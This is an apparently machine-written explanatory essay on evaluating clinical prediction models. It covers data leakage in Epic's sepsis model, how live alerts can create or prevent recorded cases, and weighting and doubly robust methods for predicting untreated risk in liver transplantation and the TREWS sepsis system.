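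An order came first in 3,193 of the 3,766 cases (84.8%), so the last cut-off changes the evaluation for most patients with sepsis. With this cut-off, the model did no better than guessing, because its PPV of 5% was about the same as the proportion of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis. The figures imply that it flagged about a fifth of the patients with sepsis and about a fifth of everybody else.

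These numbers have often been overinterpreted. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports the 0.87 as the share of cases in which the model identified high-risk patients, and concludes that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". But 0.87 is the AUROC, and the model flagged 79% of patients with sepsis. The data also don't show that leakage caused the whole decline, because a patient's record contains less information of every kind at the first order. Among patients who developed sepsis, the record held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at that point, compared with 79 when they met the criteria.

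Kamran and colleagues checked this in two ways. They sorted the patients with sepsis into five groups by how many orders their records held when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before the first order for sepsis care than on those made before patients met the sepsis criteria, although the gap narrowed as the amount of data grew. They also built a simple comparison model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, and no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

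The comparison model had no access to orders and still lost 0.09, which suggests that more than half of the Epic model's loss of 0.15 came from predicting earlier and with less data. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of the loss due to the Epic model's reliance on clinicians' orders. Kamran and colleagues also attribute the decline to both causes.

### Whether the first order is a fair place to stop

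The best argument for the strict cut-off is that an alert sent after a doctor has begun to look for sepsis cannot be what made the doctor suspect it. Doctors also tend to act well before the formal criteria apply. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before onset under Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. A model that gives a few hours' warning of that onset may be alerting doctors to patients they already want to treat.

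But an order does not prove that a doctor has recognised sepsis. Lactate was the first order in 47.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and a doctor may order it for a patient who merely looks unwell. An alert could still speed up antibiotics for that patient. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, ignoring orders for diagnostic tests, the AUROC was 0.55. That figure is arguably the better measure of whether the model could have hastened treatment, and 0.47 of whether it could have raised the first suspicion of sepsis, but both are poor.

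The strict cut-off can also count obvious cases as misses. Suppose a man arrives with a high fever and low blood pressure, and a nurse takes a blood culture within minutes. His only scores date from before the culture and are probably low, so he counts as a missed case, although the model would have flagged him easily an hour later. The cut-off keeps such patients in the analysis but discards the hours in which they are easy to identify. This is reasonable for testing whether the alert adds anything to the nurse's judgement, which it doesn't here, but misleading as a measure of whether the model can recognise sepsis. The same model will also look worse in a hospital whose nurses take cultures sooner.

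Another approach is to separate the cases by whether staff had already suspected sepsis. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* did this for a different model, comparing its performance in patients with sepsis who had received a blood culture or a nurse-led sepsis screen within 30 minutes of triage with its performance in those who had not. At Michigan, the group not already suspected of having sepsis would be the 573 patients who met the criteria before any order, including 228 who never had one. An alert could have helped these patients most, but they make up only 15% of the cases used to calculate the AUROC of 0.47.

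Another problem is that the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Suppose a model produces random numbers, and a patient with sepsis has 5 scores while a patient without it has 15. Each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the patient without sepsis has the highest score three times out of four. The AUROC would be 0.25 instead of 0.5. The effect is much weaker with real scores, because they change slowly from hour to hour, but it does occur. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, tested a sepsis model on intensive care patients. When they made the observation periods of patients without sepsis about as long as those of patients with it, the AUROC rose by 0.04 in American data and by 0.08 in German data.

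Patients with sepsis at Michigan met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, whereas the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. The cut-off at the first order further shortens the period scored for most patients with sepsis, while patients without sepsis who had none of the orders still contribute their whole stay. Some of the fall in AUROC to 0.47 may therefore come from scoring the two groups over periods of different lengths. This is an inference, because Kamran and colleagues did not match the periods, but it would help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

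### Version 2, live and silent

Epic released version 2 of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted inputs, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. It also defines sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. Its inputs still include the medicines a patient has received, so leakage is still possible. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1.

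Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems just after each had switched to version 2. Version 2 was live while version 1 kept running silently. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and version 1's from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold, but its PPV was still low. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

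Wong and colleagues then applied a cut-off like the one at Michigan, moving each sepsis case's onset back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Version 2's AUROC fell by no more than 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90 across the four sites. At Michigan, one of those sites, it was 0.80, compared with 0.47 for version 1 in the earlier study.

The two Michigan figures are not directly comparable. The later study included emergency patients who went home the same day, and these patients are easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. It also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because version 2 is unreliable for them. At Michigan this exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases, probably including many that doctors had spotted quickly.

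In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran version 2 silently for 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The AUROC varied with the patient mix. It was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Sixty-eight per cent of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among them. The AUROC also varied with the definition of sepsis. For the same scores and patients, it was 0.94 under the rules for hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under those for national surveillance.

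Dutta and colleagues repeated the Michigan test and concluded that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC was unchanged when they counted only the scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. This offers limited reassurance, because their version of the definition already dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so stopping at those orders removed very few scores.

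Lactate orders provide a more informative test, since the suspicion of infection in Sepsis-3 does not depend on them. Stopping the analysis at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, from 0.24 to 0.38. One likely explanation is that the analysis then consisted mostly of patients with a lactate order. Sepsis is more common among these patients, which raises the PPV, but they are also more alike, which makes them harder to rank. If so, the fall in AUROC is partly due to the change in patients and not only to leakage.

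*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) also tested version 2 silently, in 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. It found an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for the others. Unlike the Michigan inpatients, most patients without sepsis left quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours, so they had little time to reach a high score by chance. Unequal periods can therefore raise the AUROC as well as lower it.

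Tuttle and colleagues then evaluated the model hour by hour, as a clinician would encounter it, by checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. These hospitals had not trained the model on their own patients. At Mass General Brigham, which had trained it on its own patients, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours of a prediction was 0.84.

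### How an alert can create or prevent a recorded case

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis under Sepsis-3 if clinicians suspected an infection and, at around the same time, the patient's organ function worsened by at least two points on a standard scale. They treated an infection as suspected if staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, with the first dose between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. A patient whose doctors never ordered a culture therefore could not count as a case, however ill they were.

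An alert can create a recorded case. Suppose a woman's kidneys are failing because she is dehydrated. An alert leads her doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics as a precaution. She now meets the definition of sepsis, so the alert counts as a correct prediction instead of a false alarm. An alert can also reveal a real infection that the doctor would have missed, which makes the record more accurate. And early treatment can prevent a case by keeping a patient's organ function from worsening by the two points the definition requires.

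All three effects fall on patients whom the live model flagged, so they reach a silent model's flagged patients only where the two models flagged the same people. Suppose two equally good models each flag 100 of 1,000 patients. Both flag the same 40 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. Each also flags 60 that the other does not, of whom 12 have sepsis. Another 6 cases occur among patients whom neither flags, for a total of 50. The hospital then shows staff one model's alerts. The table covers three scenarios, in which the alerts create 16 cases (4 among patients whom both models flag and 12 among those whom only the live model flags), prevent half of the 32 cases that the live model flags, or do both.

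| Effect of the live alerts | Recorded cases | PPV, live model | PPV, silent model | AUROC, live model | AUROC, silent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 32% | 32% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Create 16 cases | 66 | 48% | 36% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Prevent 16 cases | 34 | 16% | 22% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Create 16 and prevent 16 | 50 | 32% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The AUROCs treat patients only as flagged or unflagged. The live model looks better than an equally accurate silent model if its alerts create cases, and worse if they prevent them. The comparison is unfair even if all 16 new cases are real infections that doctors would have missed. The silent model may have flagged just as many missed infections among its own 60 patients, but no one took cultures from those patients, so the infections count as false alarms.

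Wong and colleagues recognise that alerts may have influenced the orders that define sepsis and so inflated version 2's accuracy, but they give two reasons to think the effect was small. Recorded sepsis rates at all four sites stayed in line with earlier rates after version 2 went live. The sites had also used version 1's alerts before, and the only change to their procedures was which model sent the alerts.

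The steady rates are good evidence against a large net increase in recorded sepsis. They would also occur if created and prevented cases cancelled out (last row of the table), but it would be a coincidence for this to happen at four health systems. It is more plausible that version 1's alerts had been creating cases too, though this is an inference and not a finding of the study. If both versions prompt about as many extra cultures, replacing one with the other would leave the total number of cases unchanged but move the extra cases from patients version 1 flagged to patients version 2 flagged. This would raise version 2's apparent accuracy and lower version 1's.

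This probably does not account for all of version 2's advantage. At the site where version 1 did worst, the gap between the two AUROCs was at least 0.17. The gap in the invented example is only 0.10, even though alerts there turn almost a quarter of the live model's false alarms into recorded cases. At the site where version 1 did best, however, the gap was at most 0.08, which this effect could explain. In the silent studies, version 2's own alerts could not have influenced the labels, yet its AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86 were within the range that Wong and colleagues found for the live model. Neither silent study ran version 1 on the same patients, so they do not show how much version 2 improved on it.

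Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. An easier check would be to run version 2 on records from before the switch and find the patients whom only version 2 flags. If doctors ordered cultures for such patients much more often after the switch, the alerts were changing the labels. Hospitals could also use version 1 live at some sites and version 2 at others, which would reverse the bias. A randomised trial that hides alerts from some clinicians would directly measure how the alerts affect orders.

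Changes in who counts as a case can also distort estimates of benefit. After the 2024 Michigan study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other hospitals had used the same model to reduce the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*). Dutta and colleagues report that this figure comes from a study that compared deaths before and after the alert's introduction and identified sepsis from billing codes. They warn that staff watching more closely for sepsis may have diagnosed more mild cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, and the hospital then records 25 more patients with mild illness who all survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 16% although the same number of patients die. Comparing deaths among all admitted patients, with or without recorded sepsis, avoids this particular error.

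## Liver transplantation: using untreated patients to stand in for treated ones

When a donor liver becomes available, a transplant team would like to predict each waiting patient's risk of dying if they receive this liver and if they never receive one. Keogh and van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, built models for both risks and worked out how to check such models against ordinary records. They used American registry data on 43,190 people who joined the liver waiting list between January 2014 and April 2019. The models predict whether, within three years, a patient will die or leave the list because of worsening health.

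Recording a death does not depend on which tests a doctor orders, so this outcome is more objective than a sepsis diagnosis, although removing someone from the waiting list is still partly a matter of judgement. The main difficulty is that records cannot show how long a transplant patient would have lived without the transplant. A patient who receives a liver in the fourth month might otherwise have died in the fifth.

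### Three ways of building a model that give the wrong risk

Developers who build a model from ordinary records usually add the treatment as an input, restrict the data to patients who did or did not receive it, or ignore the treatment. None of these approaches reliably gives the risks with and without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues use the term "causal blind spots" for the mistakes that follow when doctors interpret the predictions as those risks.

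Adding the treatment as an input fails when sicker patients are more likely to receive it, as with blood pressure drugs in the PREDICT model. It can also fail when other inputs are consequences of the treatment or habit. A British analysis of more than 17 million adults found a lower risk of death from COVID-19 in smokers than in otherwise similar non-smokers. But the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so it probably underestimated the harm by comparing smokers with non-smokers who had similar lung disease. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result causally, yet France nearly left smokers out of its measures to protect vulnerable people.

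Restricting the data to treated patients limits the model to the kind of patient doctors already chose to treat. A review of models for patients on ECMO found 58 studies, all of which used only patients who had received it, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it. Restricting the data to people with a disease can also mislead. In several datasets of heart patients, those with obesity died less often. Obesity is a cause of heart disease, so patients who developed heart disease without obesity may have had other, more dangerous causes that nobody measured and that gaining weight would not remove.

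A model that ignores treatment predicts risk under current care. It could therefore give a very ill patient on the liver waiting list a low predicted risk because centres usually find such patients a liver quickly, just as intensive care made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data.

### Following patients until they leave the strategy

Keogh and van Geloven aim instead for prediction under intervention, which means estimating a patient's risk if the patient were to follow a specified treatment strategy from now on. In symbols, the risk is

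R(a) = P(T(a) ≤ τ | X),

where a is the strategy, T(a) is the time at which the event would happen under that strategy, τ is the time horizon and X is the patient's data at the moment of prediction. Here a is either "a transplant now" or "no transplant now or later", and τ is three years. The untreated risk is R(a) for the strategy of never treating.

To test the no-transplant predictions, the researchers follow each patient from a chosen date and stop on the day of any transplant, which statisticians call censoring. The time before the transplant still counts, because until then the patient was following the no-transplant strategy. A centre may need a prediction at any point in a patient's wait, so follow-up begins at 13 dates, 90 days apart, and one patient can contribute several records. Of the 42,820 records in the test data, 17,293 end in a transplant, 7,221 in death or removal from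 the waiting list for worsening health, and 7,883 in removal for improvement or other reasons. The rest had none of these events by the end of follow-up.

Censoring alone would leave a biased group, because centres tend to give livers to sicker patients, so those still waiting are healthier than the list as a whole. The researchers correct for this with inverse probability weights that change over time. For every 30-day period, they use the latest test results to estimate each patient's chance of getting through the period without a transplant. Suppose a patient has gone three periods without one, and the estimated chances were 90%, 80% and 50%. The chance of getting through all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%, so the patient counts as 1/0.36, or about 2.8, patients. A second set of weights corrects in the same way for patients who leave the list for other reasons, such as improvement.

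The transplant strategy needs only one weight per patient. The test data contain 7,146 records that start on the day of a transplant, and each record's weight is inversely proportional to that patient's chance of receiving a liver at that time.

The method requires consistency, no unmeasured confounding and overlap at every point in the wait, and a correct model of who receives a transplant. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is more plausible here than on a general ward, because American centres allocate livers largely by a score calculated from blood tests, which the registry records. It could still fail if surgeons turn down a liver for a patient who looks too frail and nobody records the frailty.

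### Accuracy as if nobody had received a liver

With these weights, researchers can compute the usual measures of accuracy almost as before. To check calibration, Keogh and van Geloven use a weighted survival curve to estimate the share of patients who would have the event within three years. They divide this share by the average predicted risk, so a ratio of 1 means that the predictions are right on average. They also compare the estimated share with the average predicted risk in each of ten groups of patients, ordered by predicted risk.

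For the AUROC, they pair each patient who had the event within three years with each patient who went longer without one. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the first patient had the higher predicted risk, with each pair weighted by the product of the two patients' weights. For squared error (the Brier score), they square the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the predicted risk, then average the weighted results. They report the percentage by which this error is smaller than that of a model that gives everyone the average risk. A value of 100% is perfect, and a negative value means the model does worse than giving everyone the average risk.

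They first tested the method on simulated patients, whose outcomes without treatment they could generate directly. Each of 1,000 datasets had 3,000 patients, and about 53% of them started treatment at some point. For comparison, they tried the simpler "subset approach", which keeps only the patients who followed the strategy. The table shows the average results for predictions of risk without treatment.

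| Model and measure | True value | Subset approach | Censoring and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model: observed/predicted risk | 1.002 | 1.145 | 1.002 |
| Correct model: AUROC | 0.571 | 0.629 | 0.572 |
| Correct model: scaled squared error | 1.2% | −3.0% | 1.2% |
| Model that overestimates risk: observed/predicted risk | 0.858 | 0.973 | 0.857 |
| Model that overestimates risk: scaled squared error | −5.4% | 1.9% | −5.4% |

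The subset approach made the correct model look badly calibrated and the faulty one look nearly right. The supplement to Keogh and van Geloven's 2023 preprint explains that a patient who dies in the first month cannot start treatment in the sixth and so stays in the never-treated group, while a patient who survives and starts treatment in the sixth month leaves it. The group therefore contains too many deaths, a distortion called immortal time bias.

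The researchers also deliberately broke the method's assumptions. Its bias was still smaller than the subset approach's in 58 of 64 comparisons, and in 52 of 64 when treatment had a stronger effect. It did badly when treatment was so common that, on average, only 31 of the 3,000 patients were still untreated near the end. The estimated AUROC was then too high by 0.054, close to the subset approach's error of 0.058 in the main simulation.

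The results for real patients on the waiting list were as follows.

| Measure | No transplant, weighted | No transplant, subset | Transplant, weighted | Transplant, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/predicted risk | 0.983 | 1.058 | 1.060 | 1.010 |
| AUROC | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Scaled squared error | 66.8% | 18.2% | 12.0% | 0.46% |

The average predicted three-year risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The models are fairly good at identifying who would die without a transplant, but barely better than chance at identifying who would do badly after one. If nobody can predict risk after transplant any better, a team that wants to give a liver to the patient who would gain most should look mainly at each patient's risk without a transplant.

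The scaled squared errors are hard to reconcile with the AUROCs. For any model whose event rates rise with its predictions, the scaled squared error cannot exceed 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 56% without a transplant and 10% with one. Both weighted scaled squared errors are above these limits. The weighted AUROCs are close to those from the subset approach, so the squared errors are probably wrong, perhaps because a few patients had very large weights.

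All the figures may also be somewhat optimistic. The researchers split the data randomly by record rather than by person, so the same person could be in both the data for building the models and the data for testing them. The waiting records came from 37,210 people in the first set and 24,228 in the second. Since there were 43,190 people in total, at least 18,248 were in both.

### Weighted and doubly robust squared error

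An alert that prompts a single decision needs no month-by-month weights. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, give formulas for this simpler case. The weighted estimate of a model's squared error for the untreated outcome is

(1/n) × Σ [I(A = 0) / e(X)] × (Y − m(X*))².

The sum runs over the n patients in the test data. A is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. I(A = 0) is 1 only for untreated patients, so only they contribute to the sum. X contains the recorded variables needed to control confounding, and e(X) is the probability that a patient with those values is untreated. Y is the recorded outcome, and m(X*) is the risk the model predicts from its inputs X*.

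In a variation of the earlier example, the 200 flagged patients have severe or mild illness instead of low or normal blood pressure. Without treatment, 40% of them would deteriorate.

| Group | Flagged | Treated | Untreated | Untreated who deteriorate | Weight | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 90 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Mild | 100 | 60 | 40 | 8 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 50 | 14 (28%) | | 80 (40%) |

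Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk of deterioration for all 200 patients, which is correct on average. The squared error is 0.36 for a patient who deteriorates and 0.16 for one who does not. If everyone had gone untreated, the average squared error would be (80 × 0.36 + 120 × 0.16) / 200 = 0.240. The 50 untreated patients alone give 0.216, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Weighting these patients brings the average back to 0.240.

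The same weights correct the AUROC. A second model that scores severe patients above mild ones has a true AUROC of 0.71 among the flagged patients. Its AUROC is 0.66 when calculated from the untreated patients alone, and weighting them brings it back to 0.71.

The first model does not use severity, but the evaluation does. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, study this situation, in which past records contain everything that influenced treatment but the model cannot use all of it. For example, a nurse's assessment may arrive too late for the alert, or the law may forbid using an input. Van Geloven and colleagues likewise recommend choosing a model's predictors separately from the variables used to control confounding.

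Weighting works only if e(X) is right. Another method is to estimate h(X), the average squared error for untreated patients with given recorded values, and then average h(X) over everyone, treated or not. In the example, h is 0.28 for severe patients and 0.20 for mild ones, which again averages 0.240. This works only if h(X) is right. The doubly robust estimate combines the two methods:

(1/n) × Σ { h(X) + [I(A = 0) / e(X)] × [(Y − m(X*))² − h(X)] }.

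The doubly robust estimator starts from the estimated error for every patient and uses the untreated patients, weighted as before, to correct it. Either e(X) or h(X) can be wrong, provided that the other is right. If an analyst ignores severity when estimating h and uses 0.216 for everyone, but the weights are correct, the correction adds 0.024 and gives the right answer, 0.240. If h is correct but the analyst gives every untreated patient a weight of 4, the correction is zero and the answer is still 0.240. If both are wrong in these ways, the answer is 0.216.

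The error of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the errors in e and h, so fairly accurate estimates of both can give a very accurate result. Researchers can therefore use flexible machine learning methods to estimate e and h. Boyer and colleagues also extend their results to the AUROC and calibration, but leave doubly robust versions of those to future work. Keogh and van Geloven cover the AUROC and calibration for outcomes that unfold over time.

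### When nobody recorded severity

Suppose the hospital did not record severity. The analyst then sees only that 50 of the 200 flagged patients went untreated, gives each a weight of 4, and gets 56 events, or 28%. This is the same rate as without weighting, so the model still appears to overestimate risk by 12 percentage points. The doubly robust formula also gives the wrong answer, because e and h both omit severity.

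Weighting by an imperfect record of severity removes only part of the bias. Suppose the records contain a marker that is present in 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones, and treatment depends only on true severity. Weighting by the marker gives about 31% on average, still far from 40%.

Pajouheshnia and colleagues used simulated data to compare ignoring treatment, excluding treated patients, and weighting the untreated. They built a model on 1,000 untreated patients and tested it on another 1,000. In the four scenarios below, about half the test patients received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome. Each cell gives the ratio of observed to predicted risk, followed by the AUROC, both averaged over 10,000 repetitions.

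| Who received treatment | Nobody treated (true value) | Ignoring treatment | Excluding the treated | Weighting the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 1.00; 0.67 | 0.79; 0.66 | 1.00; 0.67 | 1.00; 0.67 |
| More often those at higher risk | 1.00; 0.67 | 0.76; 0.63 | 1.01; 0.65 | 1.00; 0.66 |
| 95% of those with a risk above 18% | 1.00; 0.67 | 0.72; 0.59 | 1.01; 0.60 | 0.98; 0.57 |
| More often those at higher risk, with a strong unrecorded risk factor | 1.00; 0.62 | 0.76; 0.61 | 0.39; 0.57 | 0.38; 0.57 |

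In the second and third rows, excluding treated patients lowered the AUROC but did not affect calibration, because treatment depended only on the model's inputs. Untreated patients with a given score therefore had the same underlying risk as treated patients with that score. Excluding treated patients does distort calibration in the severity example, where the model does not use severity.

The last row shows that weighting can give a worse estimate than ignoring treatment. The true ratio was 1.00, ignoring treatment gave 0.76, and weighting gave 0.38. Patients with high levels of the unrecorded factor had mostly received treatment, so few of them remained in the untreated group, and weights based on recorded variables could not correct for this. When the unrecorded factor was much weaker, weighting gave 0.87 and ignoring treatment gave 0.75. An analyst with real data cannot tell which of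 these situations applies, so weighting is not a safe default.

### Why successful adoption removes the comparison group

All these methods use similar untreated patients to stand in for treated ones, and a successful alert leaves fewer untreated patients to use. Suppose staff in the example come to trust the alert and treat 98 of the 100 severe patients. Each of the two left untreated then counts as 50 patients, so the estimated risk in the severe group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on whether none, one or both of them deteriorate. If the estimate for mild patients stays at 20%, the estimated PPV can only be 10%, 35% or 60%, while the true PPV is 40%.

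If staff treat every severe patient, the untreated patients can show only the risk of mild patients. If staff treat all 200 patients, there are no untreated patients to weight. Statistical software may still produce an estimate when a group has almost no untreated patients, because a fitted formula rarely puts the chance of treatment at exactly 100%. That estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of the formula, with very little patient data behind it.

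In the simulation by Pajouheshnia and colleagues, weighting gave the worst AUROC of the three options when treatment followed a strict risk threshold. Its calibration ratio averaged close to 1, but the standard deviation between repetitions was 0.44, so a single study could easily have reported 0.5 or 1.5. Keogh and van Geloven advise evaluating only strategies that enough patients in the data followed.

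High adoption probably also makes unmeasured confounding worse. If staff treat only half of the flagged patients, many of the rest may have gone untreated because of a busy shift or a missed message. But the few patients left untreated when staff treat 98% are more likely to have refused treatment, been dying already, or been so obviously well that the doctor dismissed the alert. These reasons are closely tied to the outcome and often missing from the data.

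### Bounds when confounding remains

*Making predictions under interventions*, a study of the PREDICT cohort, says that validating such predictions is still a challenge because they rely on assumptions that nobody can verify. Randomised trial data avoid much of this problem, and *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) addresses how to use them to estimate the AUROC for the untreated outcome. Without a trial, researchers can still work out how far off their estimates might be.

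Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace the assumption of no unmeasured confounding with a limit on how large the confounding could be. In terms of an alert, the untreated risk among patients with the same recorded data is

u + p × δ,

where u is the event rate among the untreated, p is the share who received treatment, and δ is the difference between the treated patients' untreated risk and u. Only δ is unknown. No unmeasured confounding means that δ is zero. The researcher instead chooses a range for δ and calculates the lowest and highest accuracy that it allows.

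In the example without recorded severity, u is 28% and p is 75%. With no assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the 150 treated patients might have deteriorated without treatment, so the PPV lies between 14 and 164 out of 200, or 7% and 82%. If doctors are confident that the treated patients would have been at least as likely to deteriorate without treatment as the untreated patients, but at most twice as likely, the range narrows to between 28% and 49%, which includes the true 40%.

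The same calculation can show how much confounding it would take to change a decision. Suppose the hospital will keep the alert only if its PPV is at least 35%. The simple estimate of 28% is too low, but the PPV reaches 35% if the treated patients' risk without treatment would have been at least 1.33 times that of the untreated patients. Doctors can judge whether that is plausible, and in the example the true ratio is 1.57. Rambachan and colleagues call such a tipping point a "breakdown" level. Their example is personal loans at an Australian bank, which can observe defaults only among applicants who received a loan. When they ignored confounding, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and they calculated how much confounding would make this difference disappear.

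They prefer to limit differences in outcomes because it is hard to reason about how unrecorded factors influenced the past decisions of doctors, judges or managers. But researchers still have to use judgement to set the limits, and if they set them too tightly, they will get a narrow range that excludes the truth.

Variation between staff can narrow the range without such a judgement. Suppose the night shift treats only 40 of every 100 flagged patients, and 18 of the 60 untreated patients deteriorate. The PPV for these patients must then be between 18% and 58%. If night and day patients are alike, the same range applies to both, even if the day shift treats nearly everyone. The width of such a range always equals the share of flagged patients who are treated, so it is 40 percentage points here, and the range would run from 0% to 100% if every shift treated every flagged patient.

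## TREWS: comparing patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert with the rest

Hospital records usually show which treatment a patient received but not whether an alert prompted it. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis system used at Johns Hopkins, collects part of this missing information by asking clinicians to confirm its alerts. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history. It does not use antibiotics as an input, unlike version 1 of the Epic model, whose predictions therefore partly reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

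When TREWS flags a patient, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list, with no pop-up or pager message. Clicking on it opens a page with the measurements behind the alert, the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, and the treatments already under way. On this page, the clinician can confirm the alert if they think the patient has sepsis, dismiss it, or pause it until more information arrives. They can also order treatment there. Clinicians don't have to respond, and may start antibiotics after seeing the icon without opening the page.

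*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers two years of use at five hospitals. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital encounters and flagged 31,591, including 82% of the 9,805 that automated criteria later identified as sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. In earlier studies of such systems, clinicians typically responded to 6% to 45% of alerts.

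The PPV of these alerts depends on whether automated criteria or clinicians determine which patients had sepsis. By the automated criteria, 25% of flagged patients had sepsis, but clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated. They confirmed it in 5,256 patients who did not meet the criteria. Some of those clinicians may have been too quick to suspect sepsis, and the criteria may have missed some cases. Prompt treatment may also have prevented some patients from meeting the criteria.

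### Deaths with and without prompt confirmation

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) compared deaths between patients whose TREWS alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours and the rest. Of 590,736 monitored encounters, the study analysed 6,877 in which the patient had sepsis and TREWS sent its alert before the first antibiotic.

| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
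|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,220 | 2,657 |
| Died in hospital | 14.6% | 19.2% |
| Lactate above 2 mmol/L | 75% | 61% |

Mortality was 4.6 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert. After the researchers adjusted for how the patients presented and how ill they were, the difference was 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% in relative terms.

This design has an advantage over a before-and-after study because both groups were in the same hospitals in the same years, so a new treatment guideline or a change in how staff record sepsis would affect both. Such changes could have affected the 44% reduction that Epic cited for its own model, which came from a before-and-after comparison. But at Johns Hopkins, a patient's group depended on whether a clinician confirmed the alert, and clinicians decided that after looking at the patient.

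### How the groups could differ without any help from the alert

Confirmed patients more often had a high lactate, which is a sign of serious illness. If that were the only difference, the confirmed group would have started with a higher risk of death, and the study would understate the benefit of confirmation. But a lactate result also shows that someone ordered the test, often because they already suspected sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis will probably give antibiotics soon with or without an alert, and the comparison then counts the effect of the doctor's own diagnosis as an effect of the alert.

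Henry and colleagues found other differences that favour the confirmed group. Among patients who had sepsis, clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert if key symptoms were missing, if the patient was severely ill in general, or if it was evening or night. The comparison group therefore probably contains more patients who were hard to diagnose or very sick, and more who arrived when staff were stretched. Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only if somebody recorded them.

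The recorded variables account for 1.3 of the 4.6 points, and explaining the rest would take a fairly large unrecorded difference between the groups. Suppose some unrecorded trait raises the risk of death from 15% to 30%. If 10% of confirmed patients and 32% of the others have it, mortality will be 16.5% in the first group and 19.8% in the second, a gap of 3.3 points even if the alert had no effect. This 22-point imbalance is larger than the 14-point difference in high lactate, but several smaller imbalances could together have the same effect.

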